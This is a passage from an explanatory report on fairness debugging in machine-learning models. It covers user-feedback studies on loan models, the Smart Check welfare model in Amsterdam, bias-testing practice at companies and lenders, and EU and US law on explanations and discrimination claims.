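| Age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| **Accuracy** | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |

Every version improved both measures for all three attributes. On average, the demographic parity ratio improved by 2.02% of its original value and the equal opportunity difference by 7.01%, but the absolute changes are tiny. If 60% of men were approved both before and after, raising the gender ratio from 0.76 to 0.77 would mean less than one extra approval for every 100 women. The age ratio was still far below 0.8.

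Accuracy also fell slightly, by at most 1.6 percentage points (2.47% of the original value), or about 490 more wrong predictions among the 30,000 test applications. If the records are biased, some of these "errors" could be fairer decisions.

The improvements might not have come from the feedback. The researchers retrained the pooled model once for each method and did not report how much the measures change when they retrain without feedback. A rise from 0.46 to 0.47 could be ordinary variation between models. But random variation alone would be unlikely to improve all 18 figures, unless the figures tend to improve together.

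The effect was small even though the researchers gave the feedback as much total influence in training as the original records. One likely reason is that participants disagreed. They all saw the applications in the same order, so many labelled the same ones, sometimes in opposite ways. If one person says the model should have approved an applicant and another says it was right to refuse, the training data contain the same record with both outcomes.

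### One model per person

Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model for each participant. Over half of the participants raised the gender ratio, but about a quarter lowered it. Most of these participants also lowered the ratios for age and marital status. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not predict who would do so.

The researchers retrained the model after every piece of feedback. The measures fluctuated from one version to the next, so the researchers reported the average over all versions up to that point. These results therefore show the general direction of a person's feedback rather than how the final model performed. A lender would have to use one version, which could be much better or worse than the average.

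The changes people made to weights help to explain why their feedback had such mixed effects:

| Feature | People who changed its weight | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a car | 39 | −63% |
| Gender | 28 | −73% |
| Years in current job | 25 | +105% |
| Highest education level | 24 | −52% |
| Owns property | 23 | +283% |
| Age | 23 | +63% |
| Income | 22 | +313% |
| Marital status | 22 | +134% |

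More people changed the weight of car ownership than of any protected attribute. Participants wanted gender to count less but, on average, wanted age and marital status to count more. They also wanted income and property to count much more, presumably because these indicate whether someone can afford a loan.

That is a reasonable view of fair lending, but acting on it can widen gaps between groups. If the invented lender raised the weight on income from 2 to 3, the gap between men's and women's average scores would grow from 12 points to 16. A participant who asked for this change would appear to have given harmful feedback, but they may just have had a different idea of fairness from the one the researchers measured.

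### Watching the model retrain

Participants in the first study were, as Taka and colleagues put it, "flying blind". In a second study, 66 people saw the model retrain after each correction. They worked with 100 applications and could mark decisions as unfair, change weights, and undo their latest correction. The screen showed the model's accuracy, approval rates for each group, the demographic parity ratio and a measure of errors called the average odds difference:

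average odds difference = ½ × (gap in true positive rates + gap in false positive rates)

One might expect people to do better when they could see these figures. But when the researchers pooled the corrections, most of the group measures got worse:

| | Original model | Unfair labels | Unfair labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity ratio (1 is equal)** | | | |
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
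| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| **Average odds difference (0 is equal)** | | | |
| Gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| **Accuracy** | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as so slight that the results still count as fair, with a ratio above 0.8. The ratio did stay above 0.8 when they used only labels, but adding people's preferred weights lowered it to 0.78. The fall in the age ratio from 0.68 to 0.53 is the largest change in either study. If the best-treated age group had an approval rate of 60% throughout, the worst-treated group's rate would fall from about 41% to 32%. The test set had only 1,000 applications, so some of these changes may be noise, but there is no sign that live feedback solved the problem.

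The two studies used different training data and started from different ratios, so they can't show whether seeing the figures made people's corrections worse. There are at least three possible reasons why seeing the figures did not help more.

Each person saw only their own model, not the pooled one. The individual models lowered the average odds difference for age, a measure of bias, by 5 to 7% on average, but the pooled model increased it. Corrections that reduce bias in separate models can therefore increase it when combined.

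Second, many participants wanted something other than equal results for groups. Before the task, 31 of the 66 said that fairness meant treating people the same, whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine chose similar treatment for similar people. The researchers therefore added a counterfactual measure, based on how often a prediction stays the same when only the protected attribute changes. Its scores were already between 0.85 and 0.92, and pooling changed none of them by more than about 0.02. So the feedback barely affected the kind of fairness that participants chose most often.

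Third, the task was hard. 21 written comments described the screen as complex or confusing, and 17 mentioned too much information or too little time, although 11 praised the screen as clear. People relied most on the charts of approval rates to check fairness, but 35 responses mentioned looking through applications and using intuition. The researchers now recommend giving people at least an hour.

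In their conclusion, Taka and colleagues write that feedback can improve fairness metrics, especially the average odds difference and the counterfactual measure. Some individual models and some results from the first study support this. The pooled results of the second study mostly point the other way, and they are more relevant to a lender that wants one model for everyone.

### How giving feedback affects people's opinion of a model

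In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested how reliable users' impressions are when they correct a model. A lender might rely on such impressions, deciding that corrections are worthwhile because users like being able to make them or say the model is getting better. None of the three experiments concerned fairness. In each, the system was right 80% of the time throughout, and feedback did not change it, although the researchers told many participants that it would.

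In one experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. Both groups thought the system was less accurate by the third round than in the first. Those who corrected the boxes viewed the change more negatively, perhaps because fixing the errors made the errors more memorable. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

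The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It listed the five words that had influenced it most, and some participants could choose different words. Here, people thought the program became more accurate over time, whether they corrected the words, corrected only the decisions or gave no feedback.

Honeycutt and colleagues write that giving feedback on objective errors lowers trust. Their earlier experiment supports this, but in the new one with photographs, neither the type of feedback nor the belief that the system was learning significantly affected trust. They also suggest that people react better when feedback is a matter of opinion, as the choice of important words partly is. That might apply to fairness, but the photograph and text experiments also differed in other ways, including whether participants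 saw an explanation.

The mistaken impressions matter more for fairness debugging. People thought one system was getting worse and another was getting better, though neither had changed. A loan officer who has corrected a model may sincerely report that it has become fairer even if it hasn't, so the lender still has to measure the disparity between groups.

### Asking people to define fairness

When people correct individual decisions, researchers have to guess what they meant, so another approach is to ask people which standard the model should meet. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people who had no training in AI. Each had a session of about 95 minutes on a model that predicted credit ratings from the German credit data. They described fairness in their own words, heard an explanation of eight existing metrics,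 and then turned their ideas into tests with help from a researcher and an interactive tool.

They created 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Unskilled workers with good credit are as likely as others to get a good rating |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | Men and women get good ratings at equal rates, and changing only a person's gender never changes the rating |
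| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | Among people with bad credit and loans of up to 24 months, foreign and other workers are equally likely to get a good rating |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | The model must not use gender, foreign-worker status or telephone ownership |

Only two of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric concerned gender or age. The other 13 were meant to protect groups that standard fairness tests usually ignore, such as unskilled workers. This fits the interest in car ownership in Taka and colleagues' study. A developer who tests only for gaps by gender, race and age would miss much of what people object to.

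The most popular kind of criterion, a rule about features, is also the easiest for a biased model to satisfy. The invented lender shows how much the choice of criterion matters:

| Criterion | Does the lender's formula pass? |
|---|---|
| Sex is not an input | Yes |
| Changing only a person's sex never changes the decision | Yes |
| Approval rates differ by no more than 20 percentage points | Yes, the difference is 18 |
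| The demographic parity ratio is at least 0.8 | No, it is 0.70 |
| Career breaks do not count | No |

Most participants would tolerate unfairness of up to 20%, but the third and fourth rows show that such a limit means little until someone specifies what it is a percentage of. People who ask only that a model exclude sex as a variable may also approve a model they would consider unfair if they saw its results.

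Participants scored 89% on average in a quiz about fairness concepts, so people can understand the choices if they have enough time and help. But the researchers recruited participants through one university and turned some of the participants' ideas into formulas. The participants only assessed the model, and the researchers did not retrain it to meet the criteria, so nobody knows whether a retrained model would be more accurate than the original, or fairer in other ways.

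### Combining conflicting views

A lender needs one model, so it has to combine conflicting views. Taka and colleagues pooled labels, which gives more influence to people who label more. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, participants marked an average of 28 decisions as fair, with a standard deviation of 29, so a few users who label heavily could dominate the pooled labels.

Averaging weights treats people more equally, but can produce a rule that nobody wanted. Suppose three reviewers consider the invented lender's 10-point deduction for career breaks. One wants to keep it and two want to remove it. For the woman with an income of 36 and a career break:

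| Method | Deduction | Her score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three views | 3.3 | 68.7 | Refused |
| Majority vote | 0 | 72 | Approved |

The reviewers' opinions are the same in both rows, so her loan depends entirely on how the lender combines them. A majority vote can also go wrong, because reviewers who have taken career breaks may be outnumbered.

Developers could also leave out feedback that makes the model less fair. Taka and colleagues consider ignoring people who consistently give such feedback, partly because someone could deliberately add bias. But they point out that identifying bad feedback depends on the choice of fairness metric. A lender that discards every correction that lowers the demographic parity ratio has already chosen demographic parity as its measure of fairness. It could improve that ratio directly, for example by reweighing the records, without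 asking anyone for corrections.

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) propose that the people concerned choose the metric together. The name stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. People learn what the metrics mean, say which they prefer, and then negotiate. One way to combine their preferences is to rank the metrics by priority. The invented lender might first require that sex is not an input, then a demographic parity ratio of at least 0.8, and then the best possible accuracy. If two requirements conflict, the one with higher priority is kept.

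This makes visible a disagreement that is not visible in pooled training labels, but it doesn't resolve it, since people still have to agree on the order. In the 2026 study, 13 of the 18 participants set priorities among their own criteria, but they used different rules. Eight required a certain number of criteria to be met, including two who required all of them, and five cared only about the most important ones. Meeting every criterion may also be impossible, because equal approval rates and equal error rates usually conflict when groups repay at different rates.

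### How much weight lay judgement deserves

The best argument for involving the public is that no fairness metric is neutral. Choosing between equal approval rates and equal treatment of similar applicants requires a value judgment, which data scientists have no special authority to make. Nakao and colleagues argue that experts already make these choices for everyone, and that people subject to a model's decisions should have some control over it. Their participants, and those of Taka and colleagues, also drew attention to features that experts rarely test.

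Critics reply that ordinary people have prejudices too, and that the right to protection from discrimination shouldn't depend on who takes part. The trials give this objection some support. Half of the people in one trial widened the gap between foreigners and citizens, and pooled corrections in another left the worst-treated age group further behind. These people may not have been prejudiced, but wrongly losing a loan harms an applicant whatever the reviewer intended.

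The argument about values justifies giving people a say in what the model should achieve, but not necessarily in how much weight it should give a joint mortgage. The effects of a weight depend on correlations that nobody can see in a few applications but that a developer can calculate. People's objections to particular features or decisions are still useful as proposals, because the developer can test each one and show reviewers who would gain or lose a loan before anyone adopts it.

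Researchers have not yet asked participants to judge a model corrected with their pooled feedback. Participants in these trials saw either no results or only the effects of their own corrections. To test whether pooled feedback produces a model that people consider fairer, researchers could show them its decisions alongside the original model's, without saying which is which, and ask which model is fairer.

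## Fairness debugging in a city government and in companies

Amsterdam tried many of these methods on one model, first in tests and then on real applicants. Between 2019 and 2023, the city built a readable model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. It consulted welfare recipients, measured the model's bias, corrected it and ran a pilot, then stopped the project because it could not rule out discrimination. The city also gave journalists the model and its documentation, so outsiders can follow each step.

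### A readable model trained on old investigations

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, a city adviser told reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted an AI system called Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and show less bias than the caseworkers.

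The model was an explainable boosting machine, which uses a readable curve to score each feature and then adds up the scores. It calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The final version did not use gender, nationality or age. The developers also left out postcodes because a postcode could be a proxy for ethnicity.

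Whether the model used protected attributes depends on which list of them one consults. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's developers, lists income as a protected attribute, and the model used income, according to a government listing of it, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. Income would be hard to leave out because it helps determine who qualifies for welfare.

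The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these records. City staff had decided which cases were worth investigating, and the city admitted that their judgements were subjective, so the model could have learned label bias. The cases were also unrepresentative, because staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating but flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in their ordinary work.

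### What people on welfare objected to

In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, other residents and people from interest groups. In March 2022, the Council recommended stopping the project. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections:

- Variables such as year of birth were discriminatory because they treated age as a sign of fraud.
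- The city would process a lot of personal data to find a few irregularities. The Council's letter said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers followed some of this advice by removing age and other variables that could introduce bias and by reducing the number of features. But they did not stop the project, and the Council ended its involvement after six months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the Council would never have supported Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. A few years earlier, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles.

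The Council could object to the model's use of age because its members knew which variables the model used. They needed only a list of inputs, which the city could have provided for any model, readable or not. Their broader objection, which no explanation or fairness metric could settle, was that the city should not search every applicant's data to find a few errors.

Little changed in response to the third objection. Elected city councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. The Participation Council no longer exists. Amsterdam City Council's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) repealed the ordinance that had established it.

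### The first test

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
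| False discovery rate (share of flags that were wrong) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city found these gaps by counting outcomes for each group. Someone reading the model could see how much each additional address changed the score, but not that the changes affected one nationality more than another. The city's handbook warns that removing a protected attribute does not prevent such disparities.

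The readable model could still have helped the city find the cause. The city had nationality data for the test, so it could have divided the gap in average scores among the 15 features, as in the invented lender example. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the city describes anyone doing this, and it remains unclear which features were responsible.

The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern from the other rows, because the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city therefore had to choose a measure, and it chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too much on the efficiency of predictions and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups.

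The false positive share is relatively easy to measure, since staff only have to recheck the applications that the model flags. But it made the gap look smaller:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group not worth investigating

The table implies that staff considered 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. As a result, the false positive share was only 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, although their false positive rate was 70% higher. If staff mistakenly judged some honest non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, the model's flags for them would count as correct, and the false positive share would understate the problem.

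The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighing the training records

To correct the model, the city used reweighing. In the standard version, each training record gets this weight:

weight = share of all cases with that outcome ÷ share of the group's cases with that outcome

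Suppose that staff considered 40 of 100 cases involving Western nationals worth investigating, and 60 of 100 involving non-Western nationals. (These numbers are invented.) Half of all 200 cases are worth investigating, so the weights are:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 | 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 |
| Not worth investigating | 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 | 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 |

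After weighting, both groups have the equivalent of 50 cases worth investigating, so the model gains less from features that indicate nationality. The developer doesn't have to know which features those are, or whether the original difference came from prejudice or from real differences between applications.

Reweighing gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, the measure the city had chosen. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

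But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Parents who cared for their children full time had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighing widened that gap. Lighthouse Reports discovered the bias against parents later, by counting errors for groups that the city had not checked.

The gap in false discovery rates also grew. When groups differ in how many cases are worth investigating, the measures of bias cannot all be equal in a useful model, but a correction can still improve several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another under these conditions.

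Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. Neither the city's tests nor the reporters' could have detected this. The city could have counted errors for combinations of attributes, but with each added attribute the groups would have shrunk, and they would soon have been too small for reliable results.

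### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

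The model probably flagged too many applications because of the unusual mix of cases it was trained on. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 applications are worth investigating and the model makes errors at the rates implied by the first test for Dutch applicants. It would correctly flag 44% of the 70, or about 31, and wrongly flag 26% of the other 930, or about 240. Almost nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold from 0.56.

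The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged. Two groups with the same underlying rate would differ by that much about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Lighthouse Reports does not give a margin of error.

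The city described the pilot more favourably on openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method and had fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Neither account explains the discrepancy. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could not measure both on the same applications.

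De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model. De Zwart recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown a need for it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

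Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, whose own errors had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city had avoided dealing with that bias. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the Council had always said so. But she and other advocates wanted the city to focus on problems such as the rising cost of living. The caseworkers' bias was a good reason to correct their screening too, but it did not show that the model was fair enough to use.

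Privacy law prevented the city from giving reporters the applicants' individual records, so the reporters sent their code to the city, which ran it and returned totals for each group, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. They had to trust these totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. More worryingly, the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain. The reporters say the overall results were the same, but small differences between groups need some caution.

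### Who tests for bias in companies

Companies rarely allow outsiders this much access, so most evidence about their practices comes from interviews. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, and surveyed 267 others. Most interviewees said their teams considered data collection the most important place to intervene, while researchers at the time mostly tried to correct models trained on fixed data. Teams also had trouble predicting which groups a product might harm.

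Practice has since become more organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, testing usually depended on a motivated developer or followed bad publicity. Since 2023, more companies have had regular procedures and specialist staff, and user researchers have joined engineers in the work.

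However, more than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise or training for it. A similar number reported that companies gave this work less priority than building products. Most of the evidence is also indirect. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, but observed people in their workplaces in only three and ran controlled experiments in only two. The evidence is therefore mostly about what employees say their companies do, with little on whether the models became fairer.

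### How lenders look for discrimination

US lenders have tested for discrimination longer than most companies because laws have required fair lending for about 50 years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a team responsible for fair lending.

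These teams first review the model's inputs. Many sort them into red (forbidden), yellow (needs further analysis) and green (clearly related to credit), and check whether any are strongly correlated with a protected attribute. For the riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, they also compare outcomes between groups. If they find a disparity, they usually look for a model that reduces it and performs about as well.

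Outside of mortgage lending, lenders generally don't have applicants' self-reported race, so they estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live. Testing mostly covers race and sex. One engineer said firms had little interest in testing for other protected attributes because regulators seemed satisfied.

Many lenders also keep protected attributes away from the people who build the models, because they fear that using such data in development could count as disparate treatment. At some lenders, the builders can't see the test results either. An engineer said colleagues were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender has a tool that estimates bias for builders but limits how often they can use it, to keep them from working out the demographic data by trial and error.

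This separation makes fairness debugging slow. The most common correction method is drop-one analysis, a basic technique in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and measures the gap again. The remaining inputs can take over part of the removed one's effect, as income did when the invented lender refitted its formula. Several interviewees considered the method inadequate for complex models. A few lenders instead train thousands of models with different designs and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2% of the best.

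Executives then decide whether to use the fairer model, and some accept no loss of performance. One specialist found this inconsistent, since lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it. Another lender considers a model low risk if its predicted default rates for each group match the historical ones, but this test cannot detect label bias.

The interviewees said regular inspections by regulators motivated this work more than the threat of lawsuits did. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit rules, so some lenders may have reduced their testing since then. The study also did not include smaller lenders, whose practices may be less thorough.

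### Fairness toolkits in use

Outside lending, developers often use free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which calculate fairness metrics and offer methods for reducing disparities. Few practitioners knew about these toolkits before 2022, but more recent studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe regular use. Some companies also adapt explanations from SHAP or LIME to show the features that matter most to their customers.

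People can misuse these tools without realising it. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) asked practitioners to build a model for a realistic problem and think aloud as they explored both toolkits for half an hour. Some tried to reduce bias by removing sex from the data, the mistake that the Amsterdam handbook warns about. In other studies, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Some practitioners calculated every available fairness metric and used selected results to argue that their model was fair.

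Companies without data scientists can use automated machine learning software, which builds a model with little technical work from the user. *Democratise with Care* (Narayanan, 2023) examined four such products (DataRobot, Dataiku, H2O Studio and RapidMiner) and found their fairness features inadequate.

In *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) later compared eight products and libraries for use in hiring. Narayanan names DataRobot and Dataiku among the products that have begun to offer features such as bias detection, explanations and audit trails.

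Most of the eight interfaces, however, did not let users meaningfully adjust fairness settings or override fairness decisions. Few had built-in ways to monitor bias once a model was in use, and often no one could trace what users had done about fairness. Most showed final metrics without explaining what had caused a bias or how users' feedback affected the results. A human resources manager could therefore report a problem and never learn whether the report had made the model fairer, much like the participants in Taka and colleagues' first study. Narayanan assessed the interfaces by working through the steps a non-expert would take, so watching real human resources staff might reveal other difficulties.

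### How complaints reach developers

Companies also learn about bias from the people who use their products. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies who had asked users to help find harmful behaviour. All 12 already used fairness toolkits or internal tests, but found that these missed problems nobody on the team had thought of. Toolkits also gave only overall figures, so one team held focus groups to learn why people with certain identities felt offended by its language software.

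Reports from users also helped these practitioners persuade colleagues to fix problems. Three of the 12 had started involving users on their own initiative, though fairness was not part of their job.

According to Deng and colleagues, complaints usually reach developers indirectly, through customer support staff or user researchers, and some companies keep databases of reported incidents for later audits. But most of these channels were not designed for complaints about fairness, and developers tend to hear from users only after finishing a product's main features. The outside workers who label training data may be the first to notice that their instructions seem biased, but they often have no good way to report it.

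Even when a complaint reaches the right team, it may be hard to investigate. Developers need demographic data to check whether one group is worse off, and many companies restrict the collection of that data.

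## Explanations, complaints and legal accountability

A company that receives a complaint about a biased model can often decide whether to investigate, but the law limits that freedom. People can demand reasons for some decisions and take suspected discrimination to a regulator or court. But the reasons concern only one person's case, and proving indirect discrimination normally requires comparing groups.

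### Explanation rights in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. However, the score the agency disclosed to her made her look very creditworthy, and its only explanation was that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

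The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the agency had actually used her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. But it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

The Austrian court's expert had recommended giving CK much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list was meant to help her check whether the explanation was true. If it had also included each person's sex, it could have revealed a disparity between men and women.

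The Court of Justice did not give her an automatic right to such a list. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans. Since 20 November 2026, member states have had to apply rules that let applicants ask for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, put their own view to the lender and have the lender review its decision. These rules apply even if the processing is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an officer sign off the model's recommendations.

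### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classes most systems for credit scoring, hiring and welfare eligibility as high-risk. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main duties the Act places on providers, which develop these systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must design systems so that deployers can interpret the output (Article 13) and people can oversee the system effectively (Article 14). Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them (Article 26).

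Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to override the system. The earlier experiment with biographies suggests that this is a weak safeguard against bias, since explanations that highlighted gendered words led to more overrides but no better decisions. Hummel and colleagues point out that explanation tools alone cannot satisfy the Act, because compliance also requires risk management and legal assessment.

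These duties do not apply yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, a July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include lending, hiring and welfare.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it matters less to loan applicants than to job applicants whose cases a recruiter also considered. Its starting date is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which do not include Article 86. But Chapter III defines high-risk systems, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before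 December 2027.

To compare groups, a company also needs to know who belongs to each one. The GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, with safeguards, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment puts the legal basis for this in a new Article 4a. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the article as an extension of the earlier permission. Sex and age are not special categories, so the invented lender could record its applicants' sex under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Article 4a does not entitle applicants to see the results of a company's bias tests.

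### The invented lender's refusal notice

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants either the specific principal reasons for the refusal or that they can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

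The woman who scored 62, with an income of 36 thousand and a career break, might therefore receive one of these notices:

| Type of notice | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| US statement of reasons | "Career break. Income." |
| EU counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved your application without the career break, or with an income of 40 thousand." |

Both are true and could satisfy the law on explanations, but she cannot learn from either that the lender approves 60% of men and 42% of women, or that far more women than men have had a career break.

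She could not easily find this out by asking around. She would need the outcomes of about 120 men and 120 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 60% and 42% at the usual 5% significance level.

She still learns from the notice that the lender used career breaks as an input, which she might not otherwise have known. If she also knows that women take more career breaks than men, she can ask the lender or a regulator about that input. The lender will probably reply that people with career breaks repay less often, and she has no data to check that claim.

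Even this lead depends on how the lender selects its reasons. The commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and another uses the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose that 70% of the people who score exactly 70 have had a career break. Those with a break earn 40 thousand and the others 35 thousand, an average of 38.5 thousand. The two methods then give different main reasons:

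| Comparison group | Income | Career break | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −4 | −7 | Career break |
| Applicants who score exactly 70 | −5 | −3 | Income |

This lender has only two inputs, so both would appear on the notice anyway. But the commentary discourages listing more than four reasons, and a lender with dozens of inputs could omit career breaks just by choosing the other method. In a complex model with correlated inputs, retraining can also change the main reason.

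### Whether a gap is enough under US law

If she managed to obtain the approval rates, they could still support a disparate impact claim over a home loan. For a car loan, now that Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, she might have to show that the lender used career breaks to disadvantage women. She could still argue in court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact, but without the regulator's support.

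Federal agencies have also retreated in employment. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so people can still bring disparate impact claims themselves where a statute allows it, but they have to find the evidence without an agency's help.

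### Mobley v. Workday

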